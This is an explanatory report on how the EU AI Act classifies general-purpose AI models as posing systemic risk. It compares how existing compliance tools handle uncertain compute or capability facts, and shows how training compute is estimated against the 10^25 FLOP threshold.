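# Mapping general-purpose AI models to the EU AI Act's systemic-risk obligations when their capabilities are uncertain

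## What does the AI Act require of the most capable models, and how does a model come under those rules?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of them in August 2028. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers the models inside those products. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that supply a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model). These are roughly the world's most capable models at any given time. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote in a Q&A online in March 2025 that only a handful of companies were developing them.

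A model can enter this class because of the computation used to train it, because of what it can do, or because the Commission decides that it belongs there. Any of these can be uncertain. A developer may have poor records of the computation, a test may miss an ability that users find a month later, and a Commission decision may come long after release. Lawyers and compliance staff still need to know how a model is classified, and some of them use a mapping tool, which is a questionnaire, rule engine, test suite or language-model assistant that turns facts about a model into a class and a list of duties. How far anyone should trust the result depends first on which facts the law uses to classify models.

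### Models and systems

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. Large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, are the typical case. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, so a tool for classifying models already needs a judgement at this step, though an easy one for the most capable models.

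The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's duties, because not every modification makes a new model.

A model becomes a system when someone adds components to it, such as a user interface. The Act sorts systems mainly by use. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, "high-risk" uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Developers of high-risk systems have separate duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, which don't depend on how capable the underlying model is. If a provider builds its own model into a system and sells the system, the model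 duties continue to apply alongside the system duties, according to one of the recitals on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Act's "high-risk" category applies to products and its "systemic risk" category applies to models, so the two are assessed separately. For example, a recruitment program and a recipe app can run on the same model. The recruitment program is probably high-risk and the recipe app is not, but the model's class is the same in both. A questionnaire that asks only what a product is for therefore cannot be used to determine whether the model inside it carries systemic risk.

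### The routes into the class

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities ...". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

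That definition depends on the term "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". This standard is relative, so it rises whenever the best models improve, and it names no task that a model must be able to do. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 questions and answers that the set of models with systemic risk may change over time. The definition also does not specify who records the most advanced models' capabilities, which tests they use, or how close another model must come to "match" them.

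The first way a model can enter the class, under Article 51(1)(a), is by having high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score a model must reach.

The second route avoids that gap by using a numerical threshold. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. This total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single mathematical step on the kind of number that computers use for decimals, so the threshold is a count of operations, not a speed. A chip that did 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand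 such chips running continuously would need a little under twelve days. According to the Commission's questions and answers, a training run of this size costs tens of millions.

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the law was made. A practical advantage is that a developer can estimate compute before the model exists. The recital acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after release. It also calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add to the benchmarks and indicators, when that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In the consolidated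 text of 27 July 2026, the compute threshold is still 10^25.

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider can rebut the presumption. The article contains no presumption that a model below that threshold lacks those capabilities. This is easy to miss because a yes-or-no cutoff at 10^25 is convenient to write into software.

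The third route, Article 51(1)(b), is a Commission decision, known as designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first route, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 gives examples of the criteria: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. A model can therefore be designated because of its reach, even if it is not among the most capable.

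Three hypothetical models show how the routes differ. The first was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption applies, and the provider must notify the Commission even if the model scores poorly on benchmarks. The second was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP but matches the best models in the world on every test run so far. The presumption does not apply, but the model arguably still belongs in the class under the wording of Article 51(1)(a). The third was also trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and has clearly mediocre scores, but it has eighty million users. It stays outside the class unless the Commission decides to include it. A tool that checks only compute would classify the first model correctly but miss the problem with the second. It would be right about the third only as long as the Commission had not decided to include it.

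### What the class adds

Article 53 sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of its own evaluations, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make public its weights and information on its architecture and usage.

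The additional duties of a systemic-risk provider are in Articles 52 and 55. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), set out the Article 55 duties next to the basic ones. With notification added, the scheme looks like this:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | yes | no | yes |
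| Information for firms building on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Notification to the Commission | no | no | yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | no | no | yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | no | no | yes |
| Tracking, reporting and addressing serious incidents | no | no | yes |
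| Adequate cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

A provider normally takes on five new duties when its model enters the systemic-risk class, but an open-source provider takes on seven because it also loses its exemption from documentation duties. Misclassifying a model therefore has greater consequences for open-source providers.

Adversarial testing means organised attempts to find a model's weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The cybersecurity duty covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the EU's fundamental-rights rules.

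Notification has the shortest deadline. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has planned and paid for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the run ends that its model will meet the condition. Because the duty covers every way of meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), a provider that stays under the compute threshold must also notify if its own tests show that its model matches the most advanced models. The provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the provider does not notify and the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

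The duty to notify can arise before training ends, but according to the Act's preamble, some capabilities are expected to be discovered only after release. This causes little trouble when a model comes under the rules because of its training compute. When it comes under them because of its capabilities, the provider may have to notify on the basis of a fact it could not yet have known. The words "becomes known" only partly help, since they cover a provider that foresees the result but not one that misjudges it.

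### Dates and fines

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, its AI Office, which supervises these models, relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A mapping tool therefore needs a model's release date as well as its class to list the duties that bind the provider today.

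*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, but not its duties for providers of general-purpose models. A law-firm note on Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), warns businesses that only part of the Act was postponed, and lists the model providers' duties and the Commission's power to fine them among the rules that already apply.

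The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, so a model's classification already affects what its provider has to answer for.

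The European Commission can request information from a provider, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can also impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules, and also for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a Commission request. Article 101 contains no defence for a provider that relied on a compliance tool. The Commission would decide whether such reliance counts as negligence, subject to review by the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.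 The decision would presumably depend largely on how much the provider knew about the tool's limits.

### From facts to measures, and what "reliable" means

A tool that turns a description of a model into a plan of work for its provider performs three steps, each difficult in a different way.

The mapping first uses compute figures, test results and Commission decisions to assign a model to a class. Most of the uncertainty arises at this step, and most of the facts come from the provider itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. A mapping tool is in a weaker position than the EU because it has no power to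 demand evidence from anyone.

Once a model has been classified, most of the rules for working out its provider's duties could be written as a lookup table. The inputs are the model's class, its licence, its release date and where the provider is established (a provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there). Errors at this stage are usually misreadings of the law, which a lawyer can catch.

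Turning the duties into concrete measures then takes further judgement, because "assess and mitigate systemic risks" does not specify what an engineer should do. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, of July 2025, fills in much of the detail, but that detail also needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on just one of the Code's commitments, which covers who at a company answers for systemic risk. It analyses the text's wording, context and purpose, compares practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist for allocating four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If one commitment takes that much work, a full list of measures that a tool produces in seconds must rest on either someone's existing interpretation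 or an improvised one.

People who call such a tool reliable can mean different things. They may mean that it is consistent, giving the same answer for the same facts regardless of who uses it or when. They may mean that it is correct, identifying the class and duties that the law assigns. Or they may mean that it can abstain, returning an indeterminate result when the available facts do not settle the class.

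A method can do well on one of consistency, correctness and abstention but badly on the others. A rule that puts every model above 10^25 FLOP in the class and every other model outside it is perfectly consistent, but it wrongly excludes models below the threshold that match the most capable ones or that the Commission has designated because of their reach. It also cannot abstain, so if the user leaves the compute field empty, it must either crash or guess. A language-model assistant could well apply all three routes sensibly but answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

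Consistency is the easiest to test, because the tester needs no knowledge of the law. Testing correctness requires known answers, and these are limited for systemic-risk models. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list can confirm that a model is in the class, but a model missing from it may be outside the class or may have escaped notice. Recital 111 sets a rough standard for thresholds, tools and benchmarks, which "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. But a recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself, and this one concerns methods for judging capability, not compliance software.

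Abstention is harder to score, because a tool could return an indeterminate result for every model and never be wrong. The score should therefore reflect whether the tool abstains in the right cases. It should not abstain on an untested model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because the presumption determines the classification unless the provider rebuts it. It should abstain on a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that is also untested, because the presumption does not apply and the classification would depend on capabilities nobody has yet assessed.

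## What do existing tools ask, and what do they answer when a fact is unknown?

Several free tools will classify a general-purpose model within minutes, but most don't document an "undetermined" result for systemic risk. A user who doesn't know the training compute has to guess or leave the field empty, and an empty field can lead to the same result as a low number. Most of the tools also have no field for a model's capabilities, so a provider with excellent test scores can't use them to find out whether those scores affect the classification.

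### Questionnaires

The European Commission launched its own checker in October 2025 as part of the AI Act Service Desk, its online help point for the Act. *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, a note by the law firm RPC, describes the checker as an interactive questionnaire with definitions and references at each stage. It gives an indicative classification, such as prohibited, high-risk or general-purpose AI. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the result as an initial assessment based on what the user enters. The checker therefore can't reduce a provider's uncertainty about compute or capabilities. Its result is also not a Commission decision, so it can't designate or clear a model.

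The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes the tool as a beta version and an "ongoing project", and asks users for feedback. The law firm ZwillGen tried the tool and wrote in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) that it expected the tool to gain more depth.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, has published every question and branch of its questionnaire in a flowchart, *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025). A model's provider first answers questions about its type of organisation, who modifies the system and whether the system falls into a high-risk category. It then answers a question on scope, which includes a box for placing general-purpose models on the EU market. A provider that ticks this box is assigned the basic duties of Article 53 and goes on to the question that decides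 whether the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

That question has three possible answers and no "don't know" option. The user can tick that the model has high-impact capabilities, that the Commission has made a decision about it, or "None of the above". Either of the first two puts the model in the class, and "None of the above" leaves it out.

The first box closely follows Article 51(1)(a), so in principle a user could tick it based on test results. But according to the hint beside it, a model is "determined to have 'high impact capabilities'" if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This wording makes the Act's rebuttable presumption read like a definition, and a user who takes it that way will answer a question about capabilities by checking the model's training compute.

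Other parts of the form give unsure users more help. It suggests consulting a lawyer if a user can't tell whether a product needs a third-party safety assessment, and the questions on high-risk categories and prohibited practices link to definitions under the word "Unsure?".

The result for a systemic-risk model is also incomplete. It refers the provider to Article 55 but doesn't mention the Article 52 duty to notify the Commission. A provider that then ticks the box for open-source components sees a note that its open-source system is "likely excluded from the EU AI Act". The note makes an exception for general-purpose systems, among others, but the provider has to notice the exception and work out that it applies.

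The developers added the systemic-risk question to Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* on 25 April 2025. The tool's changelog goes back to March 2024, so for more than a year, a provider of one of the world's most capable models could have completed the form without learning that the systemic-risk class existed.

### Rule engines

A rule engine is software that applies fixed if-then rules to a set of facts. Companies can build one into their own programs, so its answer may go into a compliance report without anyone reading the questions. The eu-ai-act-toolkit is an open-source example written in TypeScript. Its documentation is listed on Pkg Stats as *@eu-ai-act/sdk*.

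The toolkit's main function takes a description of a system or model and returns one of six classes: prohibited, high-risk, general-purpose, general-purpose with systemic risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. It has no class for cases where the known facts don't determine the class. The developers stress that the function is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

The function requires some inputs and stops with an error if, for example, the user leaves out whether the system does social scoring. The user must also state whether the model is general-purpose, but can leave out its training compute, whether it is open-source and whether the Commission has designated it. The documented inputs include no field for capabilities or benchmark scores.

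A comment beside the compute field reads "triggers systemic risk if >= 10^25". The Act's presumption requires more than 10^25, so the two thresholds differ for a model at exactly that figure. People round their estimates and could easily enter 10^25, even though no real training run will use exactly that many operations. The documentation for the toolkit's command-line version, Pkg Stats' *@eu-ai-act/cli*, uses exactly 10^25 as its example.

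Two worked examples on the toolkit's website apply the rule. In *Frontier AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold and is therefore "automatically classified as posing systemic risk". This result is right unless the provider rebuts the presumption, a possibility the walkthrough omits. In *Large Language Model (Foundation Model)*, a model with 70 billion parameters was trained with 10^23 FLOP. The walkthrough classifies it as not systemic because it is below the threshold and the AI Office has not designated it, without assessing what the model can do.

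The documentation doesn't specify what happens when the compute field is empty, but the tool almost certainly classifies the model as "general-purpose", without systemic risk. The field is optional, so omitting it causes no error. In one command-line example, the user declares a general-purpose model and requests its class without giving a compute figure. Only the two general-purpose classes, out of six, fit such a model, and the documented triggers for the systemic-risk class are a compute figure and a designation. In a sample output from the same documentation, "General-purpose AI model detected" is followed directly by "Classified as GPAI (standard)", with no line about compute.

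Once the toolkit has produced a class, the uncertainty behind it is hard to recover. The command-line version saves the class in a small file, which it later uses for checklists, progress reports and deadlines. The file's documented layout has a field for the class but none for the compute figure, so someone who reads it later can't tell whether the developer entered a low number or nothing.

The toolkit also checks for general-purpose models before high-risk uses and returns a single class. A company that builds its own model into a recruitment program therefore gets only one of the two answers it needs, one for the model and one for the product. Another online classifier, described on an unsigned page called *Methodology*, handles this better because it keeps the model duties separate from the product's risk level. Its systemic-risk rule is even narrower than the toolkit's, though, since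 the page gives compute of at least 10^25 as the only trigger for the Article 55 duties. The page's list of what the classifier does not assess includes national exceptions and monitoring plans, but not capabilities or Commission designation.

The EU AI Act Compliance Kit, a third rule engine, can mark a requirement as compliant, non-compliant, partial or "not assessed". Its *EU AI Act Guide (Toolkit Mapping)* calls for "not assessed" when evidence is missing. However, these labels apply only to requirements from eight articles on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency. A separate module covers the general-purpose model rules and uses fixed thresholds to flag systemic risk.

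EU AI Act Compliance Kit's draft announcement, *Practical EU AI Act Readiness for Engineering Teams*, promises "conservative handling of missing evidence" in that module too. "Conservative" could mean that a model with unknown compute goes into the class, that it stays out until someone shows it belongs there, or that the module gives no answer. These readings lead to very different lists of duties.

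Even a clear "not assessed" may have little effect. The kit can block a software release automatically. According to the announcement, it always blocks a prohibited system and can block a high-risk system that has at least one non-compliant finding. A high-risk system with ten unassessed requirements and no known failures would therefore pass. The unassessed items would still appear on the team's checklist, but someone would have to notice them.

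### Tools that work from a description or through an assistant

Some newer tools let the user describe a product in ordinary language. EUComplyHub's classifier, for example, takes a description of at least 20 characters, together with the company's industry and its exposure to the EU. Its listed results are high-risk, limited-risk, general-purpose and minimal-risk, plus whether the Article 53 duties apply. It has no class for systemic risk, so it can't correctly classify even a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

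Lexbeam Software, a company that builds AI for compliance work, has an engine made up of functions that a language-model assistant can call while it talks to the user. The assistant connects to the engine through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and fixed rules produce the classification. This should make the answers more consistent than those of an assistant working from memory, provided the assistant gives the engine the right facts.

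The engine handles missing facts well when classifying AI systems. According to its documentation, Lexbeam Software's *EU AI Act MCP Server*, each classification comes with the facts that led to it, the facts still missing and suggested follow-up questions. The assistant can then ask the user for the missing facts.

The documentation describes no such lists for the engine's systemic-risk check. Glama's *Check GPAI Model Systemic Risk Classification*, a page in a directory of these tools, gives the check's inputs and outputs. The inputs are training compute, Commission designation and the model's name. All three are optional, so an assistant could call the check with no facts at all. The output must include fields for whether the model crosses the threshold and whether it has systemic risk, but it has no field for missing information. The check also returns the notification duty that the Future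 of Life Institute's result leaves out.

Glama gives the check a completeness score of 4 out of 5 and says its description covers "the critical classification criteria". The score measures whether an assistant could work out how to use the check, but someone choosing a compliance tool could easily mistake it for a judgement of legal accuracy. The check has no input for the capability route in Article 51(1)(a).

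The tools with a documented systemic-risk rule compare as follows:

| Tool | Training compute | Capabilities | Designation | If compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute checker | in a hint only, above 10^25 | tick box | tick box | user must guess |
| eu-ai-act-toolkit | optional, 10^25 or more | no field | optional | almost certainly "general-purpose" |
| Lexbeam Software check | optional, above 10^25 | no field | optional | not documented |
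| *Methodology* classifier | 10^25 or more | not a trigger | not a trigger | not documented |
| EU AI Act Compliance Kit module | fixed threshold | not documented | not documented | "conservative", not defined |

### A model with undisclosed compute

Suppose a company pays a contractor to develop a general-purpose model and sells it in the EU under its own name, which makes the company the provider. The contractor used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but has not disclosed the figure, and nobody has compared the model with the most advanced ones. The presumption applies, but the company doesn't know it.

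The company's compliance officer reaches the three boxes in the Future of Life Institute's form and reads the hint about 10^25. She can't confirm that the model is above the threshold, and she knows of no Commission decision, so she ticks "None of the above". The form lists only the basic duties for her. A more cautious colleague might tick the first box and get the Article 55 duties as well. Both are guessing from the same facts, but neither result shows that the answer was a guess.

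The toolkit gives her fewer ways to express doubt. If she types "unknown" into the compute field, the function returns an error, because it accepts only a number that is zero or higher. If she leaves the field empty or enters zero, the toolkit almost certainly classifies the model as general-purpose without systemic risk. The company's checklist then omits notification, systemic-risk assessment and incident reporting, all of which the model needs.

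The Commission's guidelines supply a default for cases where a model's original training compute is unknown. Someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know or estimate that figure, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) when it isn't. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives developers the same rule in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

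A tool could easily apply this rule, but the default works only if the modifier already knows the original model's class, because the thresholds for the two classes differ by a factor of 100. The rule determines who counts as a provider after a modification, so it doesn't help a company whose own model's total training compute is unknown.

### A model below the threshold with frontier-level scores

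The second model, from the previous section, was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the best models in the world on every test so far, so it arguably belongs in the class. Its provider has good records of the training compute.

The provider enters 6 × 10^24 in the toolkit and leaves the designation box unticked. Following the logic of the 10^23 example, the toolkit returns "general-purpose" because the model is below the threshold and undesignated. The toolkit has no field for the benchmark scores, so they don't affect the result. Lexbeam's check and the *Methodology* classifier have the same inputs, so they also leave out the scores.

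With the first model, the compliance officer knew she had left something out. Here the provider has filled in every field correctly, and nothing in the answer shows that information is missing. An "unknown" option for compute would not help, because the compute is known. The tool would need a question about capabilities and a way to handle the answer. Benchmark tests could supply scores, but someone would still have to decide whether those scores put the model in the systemic-risk class.

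The Future of Life Institute's form is the only one of these tools with a documented place for the capability evidence. Although the form's logic is fixed, its result for this model depends on whether the user follows the text beside the first box or the hint. Someone following the text will tick the box and get the systemic-risk class, while someone following the hint will leave it blank because the model's training compute, 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the 10^25 threshold.

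### How developers check their tools

The toolkit comes with ten worked examples and a function that checks whether the software still gives the expected answer for each. This helps catch programming mistakes, but the developers wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so if they misread Article 51, the check could still pass. The two general-purpose examples described above also don't test the hard cases, since one model is at a hundredth of the threshold and the other is at ten times the threshold.

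Lexbeam reports 110 passing tests, some of which guard against errors it has already fixed. One error meant that the "e" in "e-commerce" could match any keyword beginning with "e". Another gave realistic descriptions of recruitment software scores too low to count as high-risk. Both errors concerned the classification of AI systems from text. The Future of Life Institute had a researcher at Fortiss, a German research institute, stress-test the logic of its form, but its acknowledgement of this work does not include the number of cases or an error rate.

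None of these checks measures how often a tool correctly classifies real systemic-risk models, judged against answers settled by someone other than the developer. A tool can also pass them and still be out of date. The toolkit bundles its legal data with each release, and its documented example still gives 2 August 2026 as the date for a high-risk recruitment tool, although the Digital Omnibus has postponed that date. If the Commission changed the compute threshold, users would keep getting answers based on the old one until they installed a new version.

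The Future of Life Institute cites a study in which appliedAI, a German AI initiative, sorted 106 enterprise AI systems by risk. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left 40% unclear. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The study covered products, not models, and tested no tool, so its percentages don't carry over to the systemic-risk class. But a classifier with no "unclear" option would have labelled each of those 42 or so systems high-risk or low-risk.

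## How precisely can a model's training compute be known?

Most of the tools take training compute as a single number. That number is always an estimate, based on the developer's records of chip use or on the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That is precise enough for models far from the threshold, but a difference of one percentage point in chip utilisation or one batch of synthetic data can change the classification of a model close to it.

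An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A technical standard is unlikely to replace them soon. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

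In May 2026, the European Commission's official download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered a single version, dated 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law-firm update, gives the date as 18 July 2026. The day and month match, so this is probably a typo rather than a sign of a revision. Anyone building a tool should still check the official page, because the Commission can amend the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary.

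### Counting from the hardware

The first method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer does the calculation for each period and adds the results.

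Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds. The guidelines take the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run used about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 41%, it used about 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, so utilisation is usually the least certain input. In its two examples of this method, the European Commission took the chip-hours from the models' published documentation and assumed 50% utilisation. If the true figure were 35%, the actual compute would be 30% below the estimate, and this one assumption would use up the whole margin of error.

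Monitoring software often reports "utilization" as the share of time that a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs at less than half its peak speed. Using that figure in the formula instead of the share of peak speed could more than double the compute estimate.

The peak speed, H, has to match the number format the developer used in training. The guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, but chips run faster on less precise numbers. An H100's peak for 8-bit numbers is about twice its peak for 16-bit numbers.

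### Counting from the model's size

The second method needs no records of the hardware. For large language models of the usual "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the annex gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes.

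The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Training a dense model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

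The formula is simple, but it is easy to enter the wrong number for D or P. D includes every pass over the training data. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. A form with a field for dataset size instead of D would lead to an estimate 164 times too low.

P is ambiguous for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total parameter count gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. The active parameters, which determine how much computation the chips do, give about 2.9 × 10^24, far below it. The annex offers 6 × P × D only for some dense models. For other models, the developer has to multiply the number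 of passes by the operations in each pass.

The approximation also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the other tokens in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. A footnote in the guidelines treats this computation as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Any model with a billion parameters would meet this condition even on inputs of a hundred million tokens, so in practice the condition excludes no models.

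The footnote seems to be a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, a much smaller number than the parameter count. By its arithmetic, the omitted work, as a fraction of the formula's result, is roughly the input length divided by twelve times the width. If the 110-billion-parameter model has layers 10,000 values wide and trains on passages of 8,000 tokens, that adds about 7%. This would bring the total to about 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, while the simple formula puts the model under it.

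A provider with good records can use both methods and compare the results, which should roughly agree. A common difference arises because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. Providers need not count this repeated work. The formula based on model size leaves it out, but a utilisation figure measured on the chips may include it. A developer that repeats every forward pass does about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so its hardware estimate could be a third higher.

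### Which work counts

Arithmetic is only part of the estimate, because a developer does a lot of computing that never goes directly into the finished model. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex then sorts the common cases:

| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes |
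| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | need not |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | need not |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | need not |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | need not |
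| Experiments that only teach the staff something, or that fail | need not |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | need not |

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Oddly, this means that if two companies trained identical models on identical synthetic data, the one whose data was public would have the lower compute count. The annex doesn't specify whether the exemption covers data that a company generates privately and publishes later.

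Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent model. The provider need not count the compute used to train the parent, however large, so the new model's counted compute is a weaker guide to what it can do. The provider does count the compute used to generate any private training data that the parent produces for the new model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, is harder to classify. The annex doesn't mention it. The answers look like private synthetic data, and producing them clearly contributes to the model's capabilities, so the general rule suggests counting the compute used to produce them. The annex exempts the training of the reward model that scores the answers, but it doesn't address the compute used to run that model. A provider that relies heavily on reinforcement learning has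 to settle these points itself and record how it did so.

The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. To decide whether a model is over 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines count the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

The Commission uses the narrower figure to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can therefore have two correct compute figures, and a tool with a single compute field can't show which one the user entered.

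### A model just below the threshold

The counting rules can determine how the dense model with 110 billion parameters is classified. Suppose one trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and that another model of the same size generated them. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P × D FLOP instead of 6 × P × D. The annex gives no formula for this step, but the figure follows from the two operations per parameter in a forward pass. Generating one trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

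| Source of the trillion synthetic tokens | Total in FLOP | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 9.9 × 10^24 | no |
| Private, every sample kept | 1.01 × 10^25 | yes |
| Private, one sample in ten kept | 1.21 × 10^25 | yes |

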